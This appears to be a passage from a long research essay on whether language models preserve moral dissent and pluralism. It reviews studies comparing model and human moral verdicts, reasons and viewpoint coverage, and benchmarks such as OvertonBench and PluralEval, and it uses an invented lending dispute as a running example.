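Some people write down both their moral views and their reasons for them, which lets researchers check whether a model that reproduces people's verdicts also reproduces their reasons.

### Verdicts and explanations from Reddit

On one Reddit forum, users describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a verdict and an explanation. In one example, a parent of two asks whether it is okay to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. One commenter says that family comes first, so the parent is in the wrong. Another says that the parent owes more to the children and is in the right.

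Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from this forum in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Much of the forum was probably in models' training data, so they used GPT-4o-mini to retell 22,451 posts in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as forum posts. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments.

They put each dilemma to ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, as many times as people had answered it. Then they compared each model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people. With only two possible verdicts, the difference between these shares equals the total variation distance. It averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced it to 0.22.

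The models matched people's verdicts closely when nearly everyone agreed, and less closely as agreement fell. When people split almost evenly, the gap between models and people was about 0.30 for the pooled models and 0.34 for the GPT models. A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 0.50 on an even split, so the GPT models were about two-thirds of the way to giving only one verdict. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds that the models usually settled on "acceptable".

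To compare reasons, the researchers needed a common list of values. A language model built to identify values in text found 3,783 different expressions in the explanations, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers used software to group expressions with similar meanings, had GPT-4o-mini name and tidy the groups, and asked five people to correct the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values. The table gives each value's share of all mentions.

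| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most common values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models' explanations included few of the values people mention less often. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values they underused most. Russo and colleagues also scored how evenly mentions were spread across values in each dilemma, from 0 if every mention was of a single value to 1 if all values were mentioned equally. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, with a larger gap on contested dilemmas.

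These differences are large, but a value is only a label, and reasons of very different quality can share it. In the lending case, model B's appeal to freedom of contract would count as autonomy, and so might a much better argument from the tradition's own law. Some of the variety in the human explanations may also come from wording, since many different people wrote them. The forum's users are mostly English speakers who are comfortable discussing their lives online, and the models are now old. Newer models will not necessarily do better. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that more capable models depart further from average American answers in the moral considerations they rely on.

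The researchers then tried to correct the models with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They estimated how often people invoke each value on a topic, such as family or work, and drew small sets of values at random in those proportions. They then told a model to judge the dilemma using each set. The average difference in verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11.

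Supplying people's values also moved the models' verdicts towards people's, although the prompts never revealed what people had decided. This is some evidence that reasons and verdicts are linked, but it doesn't show that matching the verdicts would also match the reasons. Even with people's values in the prompt, the ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. A test of verdicts alone would count a difference of 5 points as a success and miss the models' narrower range of reasons.

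### The same verdict on different grounds

Other researchers have people and models choose their reasons from a list, which records less than free text but makes the answers easier to compare. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral scenarios to seven models and five people, with three people judging each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the scenarios.

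In one scenario, someone asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and gets the reply "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models called it morally wrong. In scenarios of this kind, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People cited promise-keeping more than any other moral principle, and the models cited it much less.

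A fair comparison between people and models has to allow for disagreement among people. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges' reasons by dividing the number of principles they shared by the number that either had chosen. For everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so a model's reasons differed from a person's only slightly more than another person's did. The three leading models scored 0.69 with one another. Replacing several people with several models would therefore lose much of the variety in their reasons, even if each model's reasons were reasonably similar to a person's.

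Models can also leave out suspicions that people have about someone they admire. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with people who had read about a doctor's response to fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in the main comparison.

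But people and models gave the doctor different motives. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept silent (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale), and as 0.66 points more hostile towards colleagues. Every model rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and as about equally hostile or less so. Someone who read only the models' ratings would miss much of the case against the whistleblower.

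Another kind of test changes the reason for a verdict and checks whether the verdict changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) started with 30 scenarios on which older models matched people's moral ratings, then changed a few words in each. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. Their match with people on the original scenario was therefore poor evidence that their ratings depended on the wrongful conviction, which was what made the campaign admirable.

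The reasons models give can also be too general. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts models' justifications by the stages through which people's moral reasoning is said to develop. The justifications cluster at the highest stages, which appeal to principles such as human dignity and universal rights, regardless of the model's size or the dilemma. Most adults reason at a middle stage. Some models also gave these high-stage justifications for choices typical of a lower stage. If models treat religious traditions the same way, they might defend Amos's verdict on the rich by appealing to human dignity and leave out the law about returning a poor man's cloak. That would keep the position and a reason for it, but lose the appeal to shared premises.

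### Points and combinations of points

An argument usually combines several points. In the lending case, the permitters' first argument depends on two claims, that the ban protects poor borrowers and that merchants who borrow to buy ships aren't poor. A model could make each claim somewhere in a hundred answers without combining them in any one answer.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, looked for this kind of loss in book reviews. They took 1,500 reviews of each book from the website Goodreads and used 1,000 of them to find out what readers write about. Their method groups text at two levels:

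1. Software splits the reviews into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings. Each group is an "aspect", such as disappointment with the ending.
2. For each review, the researchers count the sentences in each aspect. They then group reviews with similar patterns of aspects, and each of these groups is a "perspective".

They sorted the remaining human reviews and the models' reviews into the same groups and checked which groups appeared at least once. The models wrote 100 reviews for each of 100 books. The table gives the results with persona prompts, averaged over the books. The divergence measures how far the models' mix of aspects is from people's, so lower is better.

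| Reviews | Aspects covered | Divergence | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 0.12 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 0.26 | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 0.17 | 38.4% |
| Held-out human reviews | – | – | 97.6% |

A small, cheap version of Gemini 2.5 mentioned almost everything that readers mention, in roughly the right proportions. Yet its reviews covered only a third of the perspectives, fewer than those of any other model in the study. If this result is sound, free text has a problem similar to the one with survey answers, where a model can get the share of each answer right and still combine the answers wrongly.

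However, review length might explain much of the gap. The researchers formally define a perspective by the proportion of a review's sentences on each aspect, which adjusts for length, but they mention only counts when describing how they ran the analysis. If they grouped reviews by counts, length would affect the result. Suppose review A has two sentences on the plot and one on the characters, review B has ten and five, and review C has one and two. A and B have the same balance, while C has the opposite one. But the counts for A are 8.9 away from those for B and only 1.4 away from those for C, so grouping by counts would tend to put the two short reviews together. Human reviews on Goodreads range from a single line to long essays. If a model's reviews are all about the same length, grouping by counts could put them in few groups even if their content varies as much as people's.

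The number of groups also affects the score. Majer and colleagues used five perspectives for every book, so missing one lowers coverage by about 20 percentage points. Gemini's reviews covered an average of 1.64 of the five, and the human reviews covered 4.88. The highest coverage by any model, 51.6%, came from OLMo 2 1B, a tiny model, when the researchers increased the randomness of its word choice. More erratic output, including more variation in length, is a simpler explanation than this model having the best grasp of readers' perspectives, which seems unlikely. The 33.8% is therefore weak evidence about combinations of ideas until someone confirms it using proportions and other numbers of groups.

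Length can't explain every gap of this kind. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared Harry Potter fan fiction by people and by five open-weight models, using only texts of 200 to 250 words. They counted a human text as covered if at least one model text was close to it in meaning. The models covered 32% to 55% of the human texts, whereas an equal-sized sample of other human texts covered 88.5%. The shortfall was greatest for unusual texts. Some of the difference probably arose because the human texts were excerpts from stories written for other fans, while the models wrote complete miniature stories on request.

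Book reviews and fan fiction also differ from moral argument. A reviewer can dislike the ending and love the heroine, and neither opinion needs to support the other. Neither study checks whether a text appeals to premises that its readers accept. But both show that models can miss unusual writing even when they cover the common themes, which is a reason to check for the same failure in moral arguments.

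### Topics that training makes rarer

Generative monoculture is the narrowing of a model's output compared with the variety in its training data. Peter and colleagues review studies showing that a model's answers to an open question tend to repeat one another and resemble the answers of other companies' models. Most of those studies measure how much variety disappears but not which ideas do. In their own experiment on solutions to climate change, Peter and colleagues identify the ideas that disappear.

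The estimated odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large assistant models as in smaller base models, an increase that would take a topic from 5% of answers to 70%. Assistant models mentioned political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less often than base models did. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often, but mentioned political and economic alternatives even less.

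A second experiment, on poverty and homelessness, found a similar narrowing. After training, job retraining became more common in answers, while the odds of mentioning reform of landlords' practices fell by a factor of about 22, which would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%. On both subjects, proposals to change who holds economic power were among those that became rarer, although in this experiment a universal basic income, also a substantial reform, became more common.

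For a moral tradition, this suggests that criticism of institutions might fade before criticism of individuals, but nobody has tested that on religious or philosophical arguments. Asking the models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering restored only some of the missing climate topics.

### Many views in one answer

The strongest reply to these findings is that answers can resemble one another because each contains more. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version. Five chat answers to the same question were much more alike than five base answers. They argue that this is mostly because a single chat answer gathers the useful content that the base model spreads over several.

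One of their two tests used 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. For each chat answer, they drew five base answers, and GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered it. The base answers with content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful, so the chat version had lost little of value.

Their other test used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat version gave both sides much more often and more consistently from one answer to the next. It had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

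This is a serious problem for anyone who treats similar answers as lost dissent. If every answer about lending set out the permitters' three arguments, a hundred identical answers would lose none of the dissent. It is also a problem for survey matching, because the same training can both move a model away from people's answer shares and make each answer fuller. The chat version of Llama 2 is a closer real example of model C than GPT-4o, since it presented opposing views and not just percentages.

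The evidence has limits, some of which Lake and colleagues acknowledge. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat version's 412, so a chat answer had plenty of room to cover a base answer's points. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and may undervalue unfamiliar minority arguments. An answer also counts as "both" if it gives one weak reason for the minority side. Most importantly, the comparison was with the base model's answers. An argument that the base model rarely produces would be missing from both sides, so the comparison would not detect its loss.

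Later work supports part of their claim. Russo, Majer, Peter and their colleagues don't refute it, because they asked for a verdict with an explanation, a book review or a single sentence, none of which calls for a survey of opposing views. Zhu and Lazar (2026) provide better evidence in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which uses moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should include. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68% and 72% on these checklists in open-ended answers to 100 dilemmas. A single long answer from a recent model can therefore contain most of the points a philosopher considers important.

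An ordinary answer still leaves out some arguments that the model could have supplied. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, the checklists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The automatic scoring may have been too lenient, since the much weaker Mistral 7B scored 86% on this task, close to GPT-5.4's 88%. Even so, the gap between the two tasks suggests that an argument's absence from an ordinary answer is poor evidence that the model has lost it.

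Russo and colleagues also found that single answers could be improved. They combined several sets of people's values into one explanation and showed it to 100 participants beside an ordinary one. The participants rated the combined version as noticeably more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. Developers who train models on users' preferences would therefore have little incentive to produce such answers.

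Neither the philosophers' checklists nor the participants' ratings show whether a long answer includes the views ordinary people hold. Benchmarks such as OvertonBench and PluralEval test this more directly by comparing models' answers with viewpoints collected from people.

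## Dissent that a model states on request

An argument missing from a model's ordinary answers may appear when a user asks for it, as some did when Zhu and Lazar asked models for checklists. So one way to find out whether a model has kept a tradition's dissent is to ask for it, though some questions reveal much more of the answer than others.

### Three questions about a loan

The table shows three things a member of the lending tradition might ask, and the replies of an invented model D.

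| Ability | The member's question | Model D's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stating dissent that the user names | "How do the permitters argue from the rule that people must pay for losses they cause?" | The borrower costs the lender the profit that the money would have earned, so the lender can claim compensation. |
| Finding dissent | "Does anyone in our tradition reject the ban on interest?" | No, everyone accepts it. |
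| Raising dissent unasked | "My cousin wants to borrow money to open a shop. May I charge interest?" | No, our law forbids it. |

Model D can state the dissent on request, but it doesn't find or raise it. Its survey answers wouldn't show this, because picking one of two options doesn't require stating, finding or raising dissent. The model might choose "permit" exactly as often as the people surveyed did, or never choose it, and either result would be compatible with every reply in the table.

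Stating a view that the user names is a form of steerable pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it. Raising several views without being asked is closer to Overton pluralism.

### Whether answering on request is enough

A model that can state all three of the permitters' arguments on request has preserved them, whatever it says by default. The Mishnah similarly recorded lone opinions so that later courcould consult them. Developers can also change a model's default with an instruction, but they can't use one to make it recall an argument it never learned.

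Raising dissent in every answer would also have drawbacks. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026), which tests models' advice to Christians, gives the example of someone whose spouse cites church teaching on submission as a reason to stay in an unsafe situation. That person needs help more than a comparison of Christian views on marriage.

Unlike a library, however, a model has no catalogue of the arguments it could give, so users have to know what to ask for. A member who has never heard of the permitters won't ask about lost profit and will see only the default answer.

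John Stuart Mill answers a similar defence in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that ordinary people needn't know the objections to their beliefs as long as experts can answer them. Mill replies that nobody can tell whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. He describes how the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. Model D divides people in a similar way, since only those who already know about the dissent can get the arguments.

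When a model states a dissenting argument on request, that is good evidence that it still contains the argument, but not that its users will come across it. A model that can't find dissent when asked does more harm than one that doesn't raise it unprompted, because a user who is told that nobody disagrees has learned something false about the tradition and has little reason to ask again.

### What makes a statement of dissent good

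A good statement of a dissenting view argues from its adherents' premises, and they accept it as their own. A fluent case for lending at interest may not be the case made by the people who permit it.

Mill makes the stricter demand that people hear opponents' arguments from believers "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". If they hear the arguments only from their own teachers, who add refutations, he says they will never know them in their most persuasive form. Where an important truth has no opponents, he says people should imagine some and give them the best case a skilful devil's advocate could make. A model might be useful as such a substitute, but Mill would not accept it as a reason to stop listening to living dissenters.

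In a 2011 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan turned a related idea into a test. People pass his "ideological Turing test" if they state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as those who hold it. The name comes from the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

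For the lending dispute, a model and five permitters could answer questions from other permitters, who would then vote on which respondent was the model. If they were only guessing, they would be right one time in six. The test's main strength is that adherents are the judges. But they could identify a model by its style even if it got every argument right, and a model could pass by sounding typical and saying little. The test also needs living adherents, which the Cārvāka school lacks.

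Anyone who knows the tradition's texts can check the premises. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) includes a prompt that states this requirement. It tells a model to argue for or against a proposition from each of five ideologies. If the pairing of ideology and position is surprising, the model must use "a genuine argument from the assigned tradition" and not borrow another ideology's reasoning. Model B's appeal to freedom of contract breaks this rule.

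Islamic law would provide plenty of material for checking the dissent a model states. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests models' legal knowledge and reasoning, draws on 38 foundational texts from several schools with different methods of interpretation. A model could report a school's ruling correctly and still misrepresent the school by deriving the ruling with a rival school's method.

It is unclear whether a model can believe anything in Mill's sense, but researchers can test whether models argue better for the side they usually take. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded the usual positions of four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, and all four were more persuasive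 when they defended their usual side. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it rated the arguments against the model's usual side as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own leanings may explain this puzzle. When both debaters argued at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average across different pairs of debaters. If the judge shares most of the debaters' leanings, the debaters will win more often on their usual side without arguing any better for it.

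Skill at arguing for any side also has drawbacks. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. It learned to argue for any of five ethical frameworks in the same confident tone, but accepted users' framing more often and did worse at identifying the morals of fables. If a model presents every school with equal confidence, readers can't tell which arguments adherents rely on and which they offer tentatively.

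### Positions that models will argue for

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, tested which political positions models will defend when a prompt names the position. They used the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each of 27 models wrote short essays on the test's propositions, first without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with its proposition. The researchers also judged 248 essays themselves, and they agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo on which side the essay took in 90.3% of cases.

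The ratings place each role at a point on a map of the two scales. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call the area enclosed by these points the model's Overton window. It ranged from 0.3% to 67.5% of the map, and eight models covered more than half. Few models would take extreme authoritarian positions or ones that were both right-wing and libertarian. Each scale in the table runs from −10 to 10, and negative numbers mean left or libertarian.

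| Model | Default economic position | Default social position | Share of map covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3% |

A model's default position is a poor guide to what it will argue on request. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-v2 both start near the centre of the map, but GPT-4 covered eight times as much of it. GPT-5-mini starts far to the left and covered more than either. Survey matching without personas measures something close to the default, so it is a poor measure of the dissent a model will state on request.

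The area is a rough measure, though. To reach a corner of the map, a model has to take an extreme line on nearly every proposition, so a model that wrote thoughtful essays with some concessions would cover a smaller area. A small area also doesn't show whether a model refuses to make a case or is unable to. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi acknowledge that they didn't measure argument quality, so an essay by model B in favour of lending would get full credit for its position even if its arguments were weak.

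Training can weaken a model's ability to take up a view on request. Sorensen (2025) found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at adapting to different people's subjective judgments. Base models adapt better but follow instructions poorly. Sorensen improved both abilities with a new training method that uses more than 40 datasets, so developers may not have to choose between them.

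### Speaking as a member of a group

A user can also ask a model to speak as a dissenter rather than state the dissenters' argument. Such persona prompts can produce an outsider's idea of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' free-text answers with answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating them. The study covered 16 identities and used 3,200 participants and four models, including GPT-4, which were run in mid-2023.

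Each group had 48 comparisons on political questions, covering four models, two questions and six measures of similarity. Models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 32 of these comparisons when speaking as non-binary people, 27 as people with impaired vision and 15 as White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, it focused on the impairment, mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

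Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so outsiders often write the passages that name a group. Similarly, if a dissenting school's opponents wrote most of the passages that name it, a model asked to speak for the school could repeat what those opponents said about it, much like the teachers Mill distrusted.

The personas were also too alike. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. When speaking as non-binary people, models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used the same ones. One human participant, however, described using both "he" and "they". Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers had a similar fault.

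Replacing an identity label with a name helped in some cases. Prompts with names such as Darnell Pierre usually produced answers closer to those of Black men and women than prompts that stated the identity did. This may be because authors' names appear beside their own writing. For the same reason, asking for the argument of a particular dissenter, such as Amos, might work better than asking for "a dissenter's view", though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

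### Disagreement that the user doesn't name

Chao's benchmark comes closer to testing whether models can find dissent. It has 120 scenarios about Christian belief and pastoral care, including one about a Baptist grandmother and a Catholic boyfriend who disagree over whether his infant baptism was real. Chao gave the scenarios to 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with four sets of instructions. In one set, Chao asked for meaningful disagreement among faithful Christians without saying what the disagreement was. Three other models scored the answers out of 100.

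| Instructions | Score on doctrines that divide churches | Score for fair treatment of disagreement, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.1 |
| General guidance on reasoning, sources and referral | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| Guidance and the user's preferences or tradition | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| The same, with a request for disagreement | 90.9 | 90.5 |

General guidance improved the answers, but asking for disagreement barely made them fairer and slightly lowered their scores on divisive doctrines. The models may already have learned enough about these disputes to mention them without being asked. Many books cover disagreements between large churches, so the result is little evidence of how models treat small schools.

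The request also made invented sources more common. The scoring models flagged false claims about sources in 54 of the 2,198 answers that followed the request, or about 2.5%. Such errors especially harm dissenters, because a reader who looks up a source and finds nothing may conclude that the dissent has no basis.

Adherents might judge the answers more harshly than the scoring models did. Chao had GPT-5.4 play reviewers from five churches. Compared with the scoring models, these reviewers gave scores 6.5 points lower when the answering model had no instructions and 12.3 points lower when it was asked for disagreement. But the results of Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt that such personas represent real church members. Chao's scoring also caps an answer on core doctrine at 49 if it denies the historic creeds. The benchmark therefore rewards fair accounts of disputes between churches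 but treats dissent from the creeds as an error.

### Views that nobody asked for

Raising a view unasked seems to be harder for models than stating it on request. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 everyday ethical questions on subjects such as forgiveness and grief. None of the questions asked about religion directly. An answer that mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader was supposed to earn full credit, but the average score was 0.084 out of 1.

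This figure probably overstates the problem. Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect religion in answers to 343 questions, then kept the 150 with the largest gap between people and models. Across all 343, the typical human answer was "maybe". The scoring also looks stricter than the rule, since GPT-5.4 got no credit for one answer that suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

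This doesn't test dissent directly, because religion is not a minority interest in the United States. But a model that seldom mentions religion when someone asks about forgiveness is unlikely to mention a disagreement within a religion.

When prompted, models can supply much of what they otherwise leave out. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 555 personal dilemmas from seven religious traditions and one secular one. After the user pushed back once, two judge models scored the advice from −1 to 1 against the tradition's own texts. One line identifying the user as a practising believer raised the average score for Sunni Islam by half a point. The gap between the best- and worst-served traditions fell from 0.55 to 0.31 with that line, and to 0.23 with a one-page guide to the tradition. A short cue can bring out a tradition's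 reasoning, but revealing a belief may also narrow the range of views a model covers.

A model can also drop the reasoning as quickly as it produced it. In one dilemma, a Catholic had to decide about assisted dying for a father with pancreatic cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra explained why the Church rejects it and recommended palliative care, which earned the top score. The user then asked it to set the faith aside, and it replied that in secular ethics the father's choice would carry "very great weight". One judge lowered the score to −1. That seems harsh, since the model did what the user asked, but Mill's earnest believer would at least have defended the Church's position before dropping it.

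FaithfulBench also measures loyalty to a tradition's accepted answer, so a model that told believers about a respected minority view could lose points. For the Protestant dilemmas, Kadous and colleagues compared advice drawn from the texts of seven Protestant traditions and kept the questions on which the advice agreed. At review, they dropped two more because mainline and evangelical Protestants would answer them differently. A model could have used the dropped questions to show that it raises internal disagreement without being asked.

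## Evaluations that count arguments covered

A researcher can test whether a model raises internal disagreement by asking it a question that Protestants answer differently, but the test requires a reference set of their arguments and a rule for deciding when an answer states one of them. Wu and Bodhwani found four evaluations of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used a whole population as their reference, not a subgroup such as the members of one religion. These evaluations can show how to count viewpoints, but a test for a tradition's dissent would need a new reference set.

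### Coverage and validity

Let R be the reference set, A the set of arguments that a model states, and G the set of arguments that a view's adherents accept as their own. Then

coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

validity = |A ∩ G| / |A|

The vertical bars denote the number of items in a set, and A ∩ R is the set of arguments in both A and R. Coverage is the share of the listed arguments that appear in the model's output, and validity is the share of the model's arguments that are genuine. If adherents have checked the list, everything in R is also in G, but G may also contain genuine arguments missing from the list.

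In the invented lending dispute, R contains the permitters' three arguments. Another model, E, lists every reason it can produce for charging interest.

| Model | Arguments stated for permitting interest | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Freedom of contract | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| C | The permitters' three | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| E | Twelve, including the permitters' three | 3 of 3 | 3 of 12 |

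Models C and E have the same coverage, but a reader of model E's answer cannot tell which three of the twelve arguments the permitters use. Validity alone would be just as misleading, because a model that stated only the argument from lost profit would score 1 of 1 while leaving out the permitters' other two arguments.

Scores also depend on whether the researcher scores each answer separately or pools several. Suppose a model gives one of the three arguments at random in every answer. Each answer covers a third of the list, but ten answers together cover 98% of it on average. The pooled score measures how much of the list the model can produce, while the single-answer score measures how much a user who asks once will see.

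### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced OvertonBench, which measures how many of the public's viewpoints a single answer represents. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of their 60 questions, 15 concerned political disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concerned values more broadly, including religion, family and work. Eight models answered every question. The study then had five steps:

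1. Each participant wrote a short statement of their own view on three of the questions.
2. They rated how well each model's answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other people, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. Software grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

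The score for a question is the share of viewpoints that the answer covers, and a model's OvertonScore is the average over all questions. Participants' votes determine which opinions are grouped together, so no language model has to interpret the statements. The groups seem to reflect real differences. Of the statements they voted on, participants approved an average of 85% from their own group and 49% from other groups.

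Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Answers that each covered exactly one viewpoint would score 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to 0.687, so the models left out partly different views. The ranking depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 scored lowest on the political questions and highest on the others, while o4-mini scored highest on the political questions and second lowest on the others. A good score on American politics would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would cover a dispute in religious law.

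### What weighting by prevalence does

In a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, participants fell into six groups on a question about gun control. o4-mini's answer covered the views of two groups, one that wants stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and one that wants some regulation but affirms gun rights (about 5%). Its coverage score was therefore 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also propose a weighted score, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it, and on this measure the answer scored about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six groups.

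Weighting viewpoints by how many people hold them suits someone who wants to know how many people an answer satisfies, and it stops a very rare view from counting as much as a common one. But it makes the score depend on the number of adherents, which a measure of dissent was supposed to avoid. A model that omits a school with 2% of a tradition's members loses only 0.02, the same as on total variation distance. The answer about guns left out four of the six viewpoints and still scored about two-thirds.

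The unweighted score has the opposite problem, because it counts tiny groups as much as large ones. Only about 60 people answered each question. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one viewpoint out of four and scored 0.25. Its weighted score was 0.017, so that viewpoint probably belonged to one person. A lone dissenter may have an excellent argument or may have misread a few statements. Small groups are also more likely to reach the threshold by luck, because a group of one needs only one satisfied person, whereas a group of 40 needs a high average.

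The number of people who hold a viewpoint affects even the unweighted score, because a viewpoint is listed only if a participant holds it. With 60 participants, a school with 2% of the population has a 30% chance of having no member in the sample. Dead critics such as Amos can't participate, so their views are listed only if a living participant shares them.

The ratings measure whether people feel represented, not which arguments an answer states. A permitter might give a 5 to an answer that says "many faithful members allow commercial loans" and gives no reason. Another might give a 2 to an answer that sets out all three arguments and then sides with the majority. Two people who vote alike can also be in the same group even if their reasons differ. OvertonBench is good evidence of whether people feel that an answer represents their current opinions, which is part of what a tradition's members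 would want. It doesn't show whether someone who had never heard those people's arguments could learn them from the answer.

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them for the political questions. They gave it a participant's statement and that participant's ratings of other answers. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

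They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the ranking based on human ratings and the rankings that used predicted ratings. However, they replaced only one model's ratings at a time, so seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in every ranking. Ranking all eight by their predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Their scores for newer models, such as 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, are based entirely on these predictions and deserve much less confidence than the human results.

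### Splitting discussions into claims

Researchers can also build a reference set from what people write. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 1,200 Reddit discussions of economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its framework, PluralEval, splits each comment into claims that each express one opinion, groups claims that make the same point, and summarises each group as a viewpoint. A language model then checks which of these viewpoints another model's answer contains. PluralEval scores the answer on precision and recall, which correspond to validity and coverage, with the crowd's list as the only standard for whether a viewpoint is genuine.

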